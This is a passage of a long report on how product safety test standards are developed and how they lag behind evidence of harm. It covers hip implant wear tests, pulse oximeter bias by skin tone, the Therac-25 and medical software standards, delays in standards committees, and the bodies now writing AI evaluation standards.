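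To use a recognised standard, a manufacturer makes a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that its device meets the standard. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the firm shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the firm declares conformity with a standard for alarms, for example, it doesn't have to devise its own alarm test and persuade FDA's reviewers that the test is sound. Like Europe's presumption of conformity, the declaration covers only what the standard covers.

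FDA also runs a programme that accredits testing laboratories for some standards on electrical safety and on how the body reacts to materials. One aim is to spare reviewers from reading complete test reports, which saves time on routine tests but gives reviewers fewer chances to notice that a test left something out.

### FDA's seat at the table

The FDA helps write the standards it later recognises. Cambridge Polymer Group, a company that tests medical materials, writes that FDA scientists have taken part for decades and often lead committees. The agency reviews about 20,000 device submissions a year, so its staff see problems across many firms, while a company's engineers mostly see their own employer's. Manufacturers, doctors and other device users also help write the standards.

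In January 2025 the new US administration froze much of FDA's outside communication. Cambridge Polymer Group reported that FDA was pulling out of standards work at ISO, ASTM and AAMI, an American association for medical instruments. Citeline's *US FDA’s Absence Raises Concerns In International Standards Development* also reported that the freeze had kept the agency out of international groups. A speaker at an industry conference told RAPS that FDA at first "walked away from standards entirely" but then returned to listen to discussions of a quality management standard, without voting on it.

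HHS's report for that fiscal year still describes FDA's policy as helping to develop consensus standards wherever possible. An absence of a few months probably changed few documents, since an ISO project can take three years. A long absence would matter more, because manufacturers would then hold a larger share of the technical knowledge among the people writing the standards.

### A hip tested in the right position

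In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball on top of the thigh bone turns inside a metal cup in the pelvis. Engineers hoped these hips would last longer than ones with a plastic lining. But the metal surfaces release cobalt and chromium particles as they rub together, and the particles can damage surrounding tissue. Laboratories therefore measure wear as a proxy for implant failure.

The ISO 14242 series sets out how to test artificial hips for wear. A machine called a hip simulator bends, swings and twists the joint through a standard walking step, under a load that peaks at about 3,000 newtons, roughly four times the weight of a 75-kilogram person. Calf serum stands in for the fluid in a natural joint. The machine takes about one step a second for five million steps, which is almost two months of continuous running, and technicians then measure how much material the parts have lost. The standard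 sets no maximum for wear. Its original version fixed the cup at about 45 degrees, the angle a surgeon aims for.

In a well-placed hip implant, the ball presses against the inside of the cup, and a thin film of fluid keeps the surfaces partly apart. If the cup is too steep, the ball presses on the rim instead. The same can happen if loose tissue lets the two parts separate slightly and knock back together at each step. Engineers call this edge loading. It concentrates the force on a narrow strip and breaks down the film, which can increase wear many times over.

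DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its ASR hip in 2003. The ASR's cup was shallower than many competitors' cups, which left less metal between the usual point of contact and the rim. When implanted at a steep angle, it was more likely than a deeper cup to suffer edge loading. The standard test could not show that difference, and a well-placed ASR could still do well on a simulator. DePuy relied on simulator tests with a well-placed cup and did not run a clinical trial before the launch.

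National registries, which record hip implants and later operations to replace them, revealed the problem. In 2007, Australia's registry identified an unusually high rate of repeat operations. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. By then, the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% of patients with the resurfacing version, and 13% of those with the total hip, had needed another operation within five years. British guidance at the time accepted 10% over ten years.

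ISO 14242 was partly to blame because it required testing only at the cup position surgeons aim for, though everyone in the field knew that they often miss it. But the standard was a minimum, and DePuy was free to tilt the cup further in its own laboratory. Nor can a simulator standard explain why DePuy kept selling the hip for about three years after the Australian warning. FDA had cleared the total hip in 2005 as equivalent to older products, without requiring a clinical trial, and did not order makers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek full approval with clinical evidence until 2016. A better standard would probably have exposed the ASR's weakness before any patient received one, but without a limit on wear or a sceptical regulator, that might not have kept the hip off the market.

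ISO added a test for edge loading to the series in 2018. According to the University of Leeds' *Improved hip testing standard will better predict risk of failure*, Louise Jennings led its development with BSI, the British standards body. She says a normal walking test falls short because patients differ in how far they move the joint, how heavily they load it and how loose their tissues are, and because surgeons sometimes place the implant badly. University researchers, not implant makers, developed this harder test. To confirm that it predicts failure better, someone would have to run it on several older designs and compare the resulting ranking with the designs' registry records.

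### One number for ten people

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the percentage from how much of each is absorbed. Skin pigment also absorbs light. The calculation should cancel this out, but in some oximeters it does so imperfectly, and researchers still disagree about why.

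To test an oximeter, a laboratory gives healthy volunteers less and less oxygen to breathe, until their saturation has fallen from nearly 100% to about 70%. At intervals, staff take blood from an artery and compare the oximeter's reading with a direct measurement of the sample. They summarise all the comparisons in one number, the accuracy root mean square, or Arms:

Arms = square root of the average of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)²

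Arms combines the bias, which is the average error, with the spread of the readings around that average:

Arms² = bias² + spread²

Suppose a laboratory tests ten people. The oximeter has no bias for eight of them, but reads 3 percentage points too high for the other two, who have dark skin. Everyone's readings have a spread of 1.5 points. The average squared error is 1.5², or 2.25, for the eight, and 3² + 1.5², or 11.25, for the two. For the whole group:

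Arms = √(0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 11.25) = √4.05 = about 2.0

If the limit is 3, the oximeter passes easily, but it would fail if judged only on the two people with dark skin, for whom Arms would be about 3.4. The bias in their readings could reach almost 6 points before the pooled Arms exceeded the limit.

Testing more people doesn't solve this problem. If a laboratory tested 150 people and the oximeter read 3 points too high for a quarter of them, Arms would still be only 2.1. The laboratory has to calculate the bias separately for people with different skin tones.

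Pooling also mixes easy readings with hard ones. *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction* found that as saturation fell from 100% to 60%, the error (Arms) rose from 1.53 to 4.57 for one Masimo oximeter and from 2.27 to 7.26 for an Apple Watch. A laboratory that took most of its readings near 100% would therefore understate a device's error when oxygen is low, which is when doctors most need an accurate reading.

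### Warnings before 2020

The first reports that oximeters performed worse on dark skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published a laboratory study of the effect at low oxygen saturation in 2005, and the FDA now cites it as evidence.

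In response, FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term it did not define. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the 2025 report of a Lancet Global Health commission, points out that two people are too few to reveal a difference. A rough calculation supports this. If an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even among people with the same skin tone, then with eight people in one group and two in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points either way. A real difference of 2 points could easily look like chance.

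The guidance was not binding, and many manufacturers may not have done even this much. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched FDA's public summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that 25% of summaries since 2016 contained at least one, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A firm could have tested a diverse group without saying so in its summary, so the share of firms that tested one may be higher.

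The 2017 edition of the international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, was less demanding than the modest recommendation FDA had made four years earlier. The edition, which FDA recognises, required readings from only ten people and had no requirement on skin tone, according to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026).

This is weak evidence of industry influence. Manufacturers benefited from a small, easy test, but nothing in this history shows that they kept skin tone out of the standard. FDA had no commercial stake in oximeters, and it still accepted two people as enough. A committee without manufacturers might also have chosen healthy volunteers and a pooled error, because both make the test easier to run. Few people with influence over the test seem to have asked whom it left out, as with the crash dummies that represented an average man.

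### What small errors do to patients

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood measurements from American hospitals. They looked at patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, which seems fairly safe. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that they found oxygen saturation was actually below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. Doctors might have sent some of these people home without oxygen.

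Hospital records list a patient's race but not skin tone, which varies widely within any racial group. Martin and colleagues instead measured skin colour with an instrument. They studied 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units between 2022 and 2024, using five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied to people with Covid-19 at home. In about 11,000 comparisons, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin at the same true saturation.

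That small shift had a large effect on diagnosis. People at home were supposed to seek medical help if the oximeter read 94% or less. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in many cases. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin. For a given model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for patients with dark skin as for those with light skin.

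A simplified example shows how a small bias can produce many more falsely high readings. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Without bias, the oximeter reads above 94% about 9% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, that rises to about 37%, roughly four times as often. Yet Arms rises only from 1.5 to 2.1, and both figures pass. In the English study, too, Arms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

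At high saturations, all five oximeters read too low, and the upward shift for people with dark skin made the readings more accurate and caused fewer false alarms. But a missed case of low oxygen is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, so fewer false alarms don't make up for more missed cases. The patients in the study were critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers can make the bias worse, so the devices may do somewhat better in home use, the purpose the health service bought them for.

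### The revisions

FDA warned the public about the limits of pulse oximeters in February 2021. It then commissioned studies, held expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and published a discussion paper between the panels. It released new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), in January 2025. ISO published a revision of its standard in April 2026.

| Document | People tested | Skin tone | What the laboratory reports |
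|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | At least 10 | At least two people, or 15% if more, "darkly pigmented" | Arms |
| ISO standard, 2017 | At least 10 | No requirement | Arms |
| FDA draft, 2025 | At least 150 | At least 25% in each of three groups, from light to dark | Arms, and differences in bias between skin tones |
| ISO standard, 2026 | More than in 2017 | A more diverse group | Arms, with a lower maximum, and differences in bias |

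The FDA's draft recommends at least 3,000 comparisons, spread across low, middle and high saturations so that easy readings don't dominate. The root-mean-square error (Arms) must be below 3%. The largest difference in bias between any two of the three skin-tone groups must be below 3.5 points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%. Manufacturers must meet these limits with statistical confidence, so an average that falls below them by chance isn't enough. The oximeter in the ten-person example would fail at the higher saturations because its difference of 3 points exceeds the 1.5-point limit.

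Martin and colleagues consider even this too lenient. The 1.5-point limit is at the upper end of the differences they measured, which were enough to cause many more missed cases. The limit is stricter than it looks because makers must meet it with statistical confidence, so a device with a true difference of 1.5 points would almost always fail. But a device with a true difference of 1 point could pass if its maker tested enough people. In the simplified example above, a bias of 1 point would raise the share of missed cases from 9% to 25%.

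Lipnick and colleagues also found a weakness in how the draft sorts participants into the three skin-colour groups. A laboratory would compare each person's forehead with a colour chart, so the result depends on the judgment of the person holding the chart. The draft requires an instrument to confirm dark skin in at least half of the darkest group. Since that group can be as small as a quarter of the participants, as few as one participant in eight might have skin that the instrument measures as dark. Lipnick and colleagues would define all three groups by instrument, as ISO's committee was then proposing to do.

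Committees on respiratory and medical electrical equipment prepared the ISO revision with their European counterpart. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) covers requirements "achievable within the limits of existing technology". This is reasonable for a standard that firms worldwide must be able to meet, but it ties the threshold to what manufacturers can already build, and they know more about that than anyone else on the committees. A threshold based on patients would start from how many missed cases of low oxygen doctors can accept.

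The consensus committee nevertheless finished before FDA. In October 2026, FDA put the final version of its guidance on a second-tier list of documents to publish in the coming year if resources permit, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The draft guidance refers to an annex of the 2017 ISO standard for its test method, but the annex with that letter in the new edition describes simulators and calibrators, so FDA will have to update the reference.

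At least one manufacturer has moved faster than the guidance. In June 2026 Medtronic announced that FDA had cleared a new oximeter system, which the company had tested on people across the full range of skin tones. Medtronic mentioned the new ISO standard in its announcement, but it had reported its study results earlier in the year. The expected rule change may have encouraged the work. FDA had also said that some oximeters already on sale might meet its new criteria. If so, the technology was adequate for some time before the standards required anyone to prove it.

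### The case for small, standard tests

Manufacturers have good reasons to want a small test that is the same everywhere. The test needs human volunteers because electronic simulators don't reproduce everything that affects an oximeter's accuracy, and each extra volunteer has to undergo low oxygen and repeated blood sampling from an artery. A common procedure also lets a firm use one study in many countries and lets hospitals compare products.

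Some independent researchers share the concern about cost. Lipnick and colleagues agree that ten people were too few, but they warn that few laboratories worldwide can run a study of 150. They think perhaps only one or two manufacturers could do so soon. The market might then shrink, prices might rise, and hospitals in poorer countries might have to go without oximeters. A patient with no oximeter is worse off than one whose oximeter reads a point too high. Lipnick's laboratory tests oximeters, so he knows the capacity problem firsthand, but he also has a professional interest in how these studies are designed.

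They propose an adaptive study, which starts small and adds people only if the results are unclear. FDA's draft mentions this option but doesn't give a minimum size. If an oximeter's average error again varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing two groups of 20 gives a margin of error of about 0.9 points on the difference. Two groups of 50 reduce it to about 0.6. An oximeter with almost no difference between skin tones could often pass with the smaller groups, while a doubtful one would need the larger groups, so the cost of larger studies would fall mostly on firms with weaker products.

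Cost is a much weaker defence of the old tests as a whole. A laboratory that has already paid for ten volunteers can report the bias for each of them at almost no extra expense. Results from only two people with dark skin would be imprecise, but regulators could have combined the figures from dozens of devices and seen the pattern years earlier. Comparability doesn't justify pooling the errors either. Buyers can compare oximeters by Arms, but two with the same Arms may differ greatly in how often they miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

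Standard tests also leave manufacturers room to choose favourable conditions. Firms may run their own studies, and many laboratories warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow and strengthen the signal. Lipnick and colleagues cite some evidence that warming can hide differences between skin tones. Warming hands resembles charging a car's battery before an emissions test, since both are lawful and improve the result without improving the product. Patients often have poor circulation, and *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* acknowledges that results from healthy volunteers give no information about them.

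In its draft, FDA asks firms to report how strong the pulse signal was during the study, but it does not forbid warming. A ban would require no extra volunteers, although laboratories might have to repeat some readings because of weaker signals. It would also make results from different firms easier to compare, which is one of the reasons manufacturers give for wanting a standard test.

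## How long standards lagged, and why

The international pulse oximeter standard first covered differences between skin tones in 2026, nearly 40 years after the first reports of a problem, 21 years after a laboratory study measured it, and five years after the FDA warned the public. The length of the lag depends on the starting date, so a claim that a standard lagged means little without one.

### Four kinds of lag

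Discovery lag is the time between a product's wide use and the first evidence of harm. Response lag runs from that evidence to a standard that measures the harm. Adoption lag runs from the standard's publication to its legal force. Revision lag is the time between learning that a test has a defect and correcting it. Each lag has its own remedy, so better injury records, for example, shorten discovery lag but don't help a carmaker redesign a roof sooner.

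| Case | Lag | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof strength | Adoption | First rule, 1971 | In force, 1973 | 2 |
| Roof strength | Revision | NHTSA settles for testing one side, 1971 | Rule requires both sides, 2009 | 38 |
| Roof strength | Adoption | Revised rule, 2009 | Most lighter vehicles must comply, 2015 | 6 |
| Female dummies | Revision | NHTSA's researchers note the lack of data on female tissue, 1998 | Design of the THOR-05F finished, 2025, with a rule still to come | 27 or more |
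| European driving cycle | Revision | First year with a measured gap, 2001 | Governments adopt the new test, 2014 | 13 |
| European driving cycle | Adoption | New test adopted, 2014 | Compulsory for new models, 2017 | 3 |
| Hip simulators | Discovery | DePuy's ASR hip goes on sale, 2003 | Australian registry finds a high failure rate, 2007 | 4 |
| Hip simulators | Response | Registry's finding, 2007 | Test for edge loading, 2018 | 11 |
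| Pulse oximeters | Response | Laboratory study, 2005 | ISO standard covers bias by skin tone, 2026 | 21 |
| Pulse oximeters | Revision | FDA's public warning, 2021 | Same ISO standard, 2026 | 5 |

Agreeing on a better test usually took much longer than putting it into force. Some of the starting dates are debatable, though. For fuel use, the starting date of 2001 is the first year in the researchers' data, and officials may not have noticed the gap until later. Response and revision also overlap when a test exists but misses the harm, as the hip simulator test did.

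Discovery lag is the hardest lag to measure. It is reported here only for hip implants, because registries count failed implants by model. No comparable record shows which crash injuries a stronger roof would have prevented. These cases are also well known because something went wrong, so their average lag would be a poor guide to ordinary standards.

### From the Therac-25 to a software standard

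Regulators at first had no medical software standard to revise. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-ray beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

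AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent such accidents. The company left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and government files. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation and some code from an older machine. Several of the software's tasks shared the same memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task finished first. The Therac-20 contained related errors, but its interlocks kept them from injuring anyone.

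In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety but excluded programming errors, assuming that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and did not justify the number.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, although only 11 machines were in use. The first, a woman in Georgia, received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical single dose of about 200. Her hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have done this, and the company's engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Ontario, the display read "no dose", so the operator repeatedly pressed the key to proceed. Operators were used to such messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 minor malfunctions on some days.

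AECL blamed the Ontario accident on a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault but claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Washington State that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. The FDA had checked the switch repair but did not declare the machine defective until that May, after two more overdoses in Texas. In February 1987, the FDA told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and the ban lasted until August.

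The discovery lag was therefore less than three years if measured to the first injury, but the manufacturer denied the evidence for almost another year. Hospitals did not have to report accidents to the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990. Congress's auditors had found that the agency knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

A standard for medical software took much longer. FDA drafted a general software policy in 1989 but withdrew it in 2005. Software products had by then become too varied and complex for it, according to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019). According to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), FDA also studied software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 and found that over 90% of the failures came from design errors, generally because the firm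 had not validated its software before routine production. FDA's quality rules of 1997 covered software development.

The consensus standards came 11 to 21 years after the first overdose. In May 1996 the IEC published IEC 60601-1-4, which set requirements for designing medical equipment that contains programmable electronics. In June 2001 the American association AAMI issued a standard specifically for medical software, based on a general software standard from 1995. IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, followed in 2006.

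IEC 62304 and AAMI's *Medical device software* (2001) both set out work that a manufacturer must do and document, such as writing down requirements, analysing hazards, testing each part and controlling later changes. They take this approach because, as the AAMI standard explains, it is "nearly impossible to measure software" to determine whether it meets its specifications. IEC 62304 contains no measure of safety comparable to a head injury score, but it does sort software into three safety classes and requires the most work for the riskiest.

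Such a standard would have forced AECL to include software in its safety analysis, which might well have exposed the danger. It could not have guaranteed a safe machine, because complex software always contains further errors. Leveson and Turner warn that a firm may limit its safety efforts if it believes following a standard fulfils its responsibilities.

Device makers employed at least 17 of the 25 members of AAMI's committee, about twice the share that ANSI has historically considered balanced for a safety-related standard. The committee's two chairs came from Medtronic and FDA, and no member represented hospitals or patients. One stated purpose of the standard was to shorten FDA's reviews by reducing the material firms had to submit, so the industry had a reason to want it quickly. The committee finished about three years after FDA published its first list of recognised standards.

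The same firms have less reason to want a revision. The first substantial change, IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), came nine years after IEC 62304. Work on a full second edition had restarted in October 2014. Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz explain in *IEC 62304 Ed. 2* that the revisers avoided major changes, partly because firms would have had to change their processes and retrain staff. They did add cybersecurity, which device makers could largely ignore when their products were not connected to outside networks. That draft was marked as withdrawn around the start of 2022. A new draft in 2025 drew almost 1,500 comments, and the second edition may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers.

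### Committees as a war of attrition

The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months, just over seven years, in 1991, though by 1999 it was finishing a fifth of its standards in under three years. The European average is still about six years. Formal voting and comment periods account for little of this time, adding up to 38 to 46 weeks under the ISO/IEC rules if a draft passes each stage the first time. Most of the remaining time goes into drafting, testing and arguing.

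*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models the arguing in a standards committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives up. In a simplified version, two firms make equally good proposals and the committee can adopt only one. The winner receives an amount *a*, and the firm that concedes receives a smaller amount *b*, perhaps because it has to redesign its product. Neither receives anything until one concedes.

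If r is the yearly discount rate, waiting costs a firm rb a year, because it postpones the payoff from conceding. But the rival might concede first, which would be worth a − b more. In equilibrium the two sides balance:

rate at which the rival concedes × (a − b) = rb

Each firm therefore concedes at a rate of rb ÷ (a − b) a year. Either concession ends the dispute, so the average wait is half as long as it would be for one firm:

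expected delay = (a − b) ÷ (2rb)

Suppose b is 1 and r is 0.1. If winning is worth 1.2, the expected delay is 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or one year. If winning is worth 1.6, it is three years. On average the firms gain nothing from fighting, because the delay uses up the extra value of winning. In the second example, each firm can expect 1, the same as if it had conceded immediately. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given each an average of 1.3.

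In the full model, the proposals differ in quality, and each firm knows only the quality of its own. A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and wins. Delay therefore has some value, because it selects the better proposal. Whether this justifies the wait depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, the winner's extra payoff as a share of the loser's payoff. That share is 20% in the first example above and 60% in the second.

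In one of their simple cases, for any proposal, the proposals at least as good as it are on average 50% better. The firms should then hold out until only one proposal is left if vested interest is below 50%, and choose at random immediately if it is above. With many other distributions of quality, it is best to let the firms hold out for a while, so that weak proposals drop out, and then choose at random. A committee is unlikely to toss a coin, but it can give neutral members a deciding vote.

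In the model, meeting more often would help little, because most of the delay comes from each side waiting for the other to give in. Starting earlier would help more, because firms would have less invested in their own designs, but engineers would also know less. An early internet standard, for instance, allowed for far too few addresses.

Farrell and Simcoe mainly had compatibility standards in mind, where everyone loses until there is agreement. But a firm may do well without a safety test. If each firm in the first example earned 0.05 a year while there was no standard, waiting would cost it 0.05 a year instead of 0.1, and the expected delay would double to two years. If each earned 0.1, neither would have any reason to concede. The model therefore probably understates delay when firms profit from having no test, unless the committee can outvote them.

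In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested a related model using 2,601 drafts from 1993 to 2003 from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days. Those that became informational or experimental documents went through the same process in an average of 595 days, and firms have little reason to fight over these because they carry no official endorsement.

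The difference could also arise because standards are more complex. Simcoe therefore looked at how the time changed as the share of committee participants from companies rose. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days for standards, beyond any change for the other documents. The share rose about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard.

The main weakness of this comparison is that authors could move a contested standard to the easier track. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as "must" in the first draft, which indicate that the authors intended a standard. His results are good evidence that commercial stakes slow committees, but the size of the effect may not carry over to safety tests. He also notes that some delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee deliberates.

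### Other causes of delay

Conflicting interests are the most convincing explanation for a delay when a workable method already exists and firms oppose it. The two-sided roof test is such a case, although NHTSA could have overruled the carmakers sooner and shares the blame for the 38-year delay.

Missing science better explains the delay in some medical standards. Leah Guenther, vice chair of the ASTM subcommittee on joint replacements, says in BONEZONE's *Why Engineers Need to Understand Consensus Standards* that it is hard to write a standard for new technology without clinical data to support it. The data on a new hip accumulate only as patients use it. But a shortage of data does not always delay a standard, as NHTSA's head injury limits for children show. And oximeter laboratories could have reported that skin pigment biases readings without knowing why.

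Agencies also run short of staff and money, which may further delay FDA's oximeter guidance. Manufacturers have sometimes wanted the agency to move faster. MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track* quotes complaints from the 1990s that FDA had added little to its software guidance and that the latest edition of one useful document was from 1991.

Adoption lag is mostly deliberate, because firms need time to redesign products and factories. For example, US law required four years' notice for new standards on heavy truck engines. Firms can gain extra time by overstating how long they need, so the best check is whether some products already meet the requirement, as a few diesel cars did before Europe introduced its road test.

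Courts caused less delay than the prominence of some lawsuits suggests. NHTSA published a better crash dummy specification only about a year after the 1972 ruling on the dummy.

### Fast standards and slow government rules

The new dummy specification shows how fast an agency can act when it wants the result and has a clear task and a deadline. IIHS also quickly extended its small overlap ratings to the passenger's side, because it already had the test equipment and didn't need the carmakers' consent.

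But taking a measure away from a committee does not reliably speed it up. OSHA took almost ten years to issue its rule on grain dust, and the FTC took even longer to withdraw its cigarette guidance.

FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) told firms what to submit for review of medical software. It replaced a version that was only seven years old, but FDA took 18 years to replace it with *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). According to a lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green, the agency's reviewers had stopped following the 2005 document long before then, so it was mostly as if firms had no guidance. During those 18 years, the IEC's committee published its medical software standard, IEC 62304, and amended it once.

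## Who is writing AI evaluation standards

Most AI standards prescribe a process, as IEC 62304 does for medical software. By December 2026, several bodies had issued documents on how to test AI systems or manage their risks, but very few include a test, and even fewer set a threshold.

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, where national standards bodies vote under the usual ISO and IEC rules. The committee's 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, which ISO published in November 2025, applies an older family of software-testing standards to AI. Testers using it start from the risks of a particular system and choose methods to suit them. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which roughly means checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. A second version of its draft reached the approval stage in February 2026 (ISO, 2026).

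The Frontier Model Forum is an association of the leading AI developers. Its early guidance, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, came from interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member firms, with outside researchers' views added "where possible". The developers were thus setting out how they thought their own products should be tested. The Forum called the advice preliminary, and nobody had to follow it.

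The other main bodies are a European committee, the US standards institute NIST, a network of government AI institutes, and MLCommons, an industry consortium.

| Body | Main document | Who decides | Who pays | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 42119 series | National standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers, national bodies and buyers of the standards | A process |
| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286 | National standards bodies, then the European Commission for legal effect | Much the same, with some EU funding | A process |
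| NIST | Draft AI 800-2, and AI 800-3 | The agency, after public comment on the draft | US government | A process and statistical methods |
| Network of government institutes | Best-practice document of July 2026 | The member institutes | Their governments | A process |
| Frontier Model Forum | Early best practices | The member firms | The member firms | A process |
| MLCommons | AILuminate | The consortium | Its members, among others | A test with thresholds |

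### Europe's late standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. Several of the published ones have little to do with safety tests, including a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

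EN 18286 is the first of them made specifically for the Act. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of firms that provide high-risk AI, covering governance, documentation and control of the product throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard changes much less for evaluation than CEN-CENELEC's announcement that it "changes everything" suggests, because a firm can keep excellent records of a test that measures the wrong thing.

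An approved standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August, when firms would have had no harmonised standard to rely on for any of them.

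The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on how AI systems should log events, was due to go to national bodies for comment in February 2025, according to a catalogue entry. The committee sent it in May 2026, more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out the same month, over eight months late, and so did CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026).

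In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready, with a latest date for each group of systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting amendment, in force since 27 July, sets fixed dates instead. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products with their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

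The new timetable is still tight. The catalogue gives the end of May 2027 as the expected date for the logging standard. If the Commission then takes about three months, as it did for EN 18286, the standard will take legal effect around the start of September, leaving firms three months to apply it. This assumes no further delays, which is optimistic given the committee's record.

JTC 21 may have been late without anyone stalling, because the technology it was writing about kept changing. But the postponement gives firms that dislike a legal duty less reason to hurry the next standard, because they have seen a late one help to postpone such a duty. Fixed dates are better in this respect than the Commission's first proposal, under which further delay in the committee could have delayed the law further.

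CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft can skip its final vote if the earlier enquiry vote is positive. The committee then leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version. This could save months, but a defect that a laboratory found during the enquiry would remain in the published standard. The first standard seems not to have skipped the final vote, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) shows a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

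### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. That is well above the one-third that ANSI customarily allows any one interest category, but ANSI's limit does not bind European committees. ANSI also counts producers and users separately, whereas the Observatory's figure combines them, even though a bank that buys AI systems may well want stricter tests than the developer that sells them.

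Consultants are the hardest group to classify. Some work mostly for developers. Others earn their living by helping customers comply, so they might favour a demanding standard, or at least a complicated one. The argument over ISO's tobacco committee centred on a similar problem.

The count also covers people rather than votes, which belong to the national bodies. CEN-CENELEC stresses that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a fair reply to the charge that companies can pass what they like, but a weaker reply to the concern about drafting, because a text already exists by the time of the enquiry. A civil society group with one part-time expert can comment on that text but will struggle to replace it.

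### What the government institutes agreed on

Governments have mostly worked outside the standards committees. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In July 2026 it met in Seoul alongside industry and civil society groups and finished its first guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British member, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

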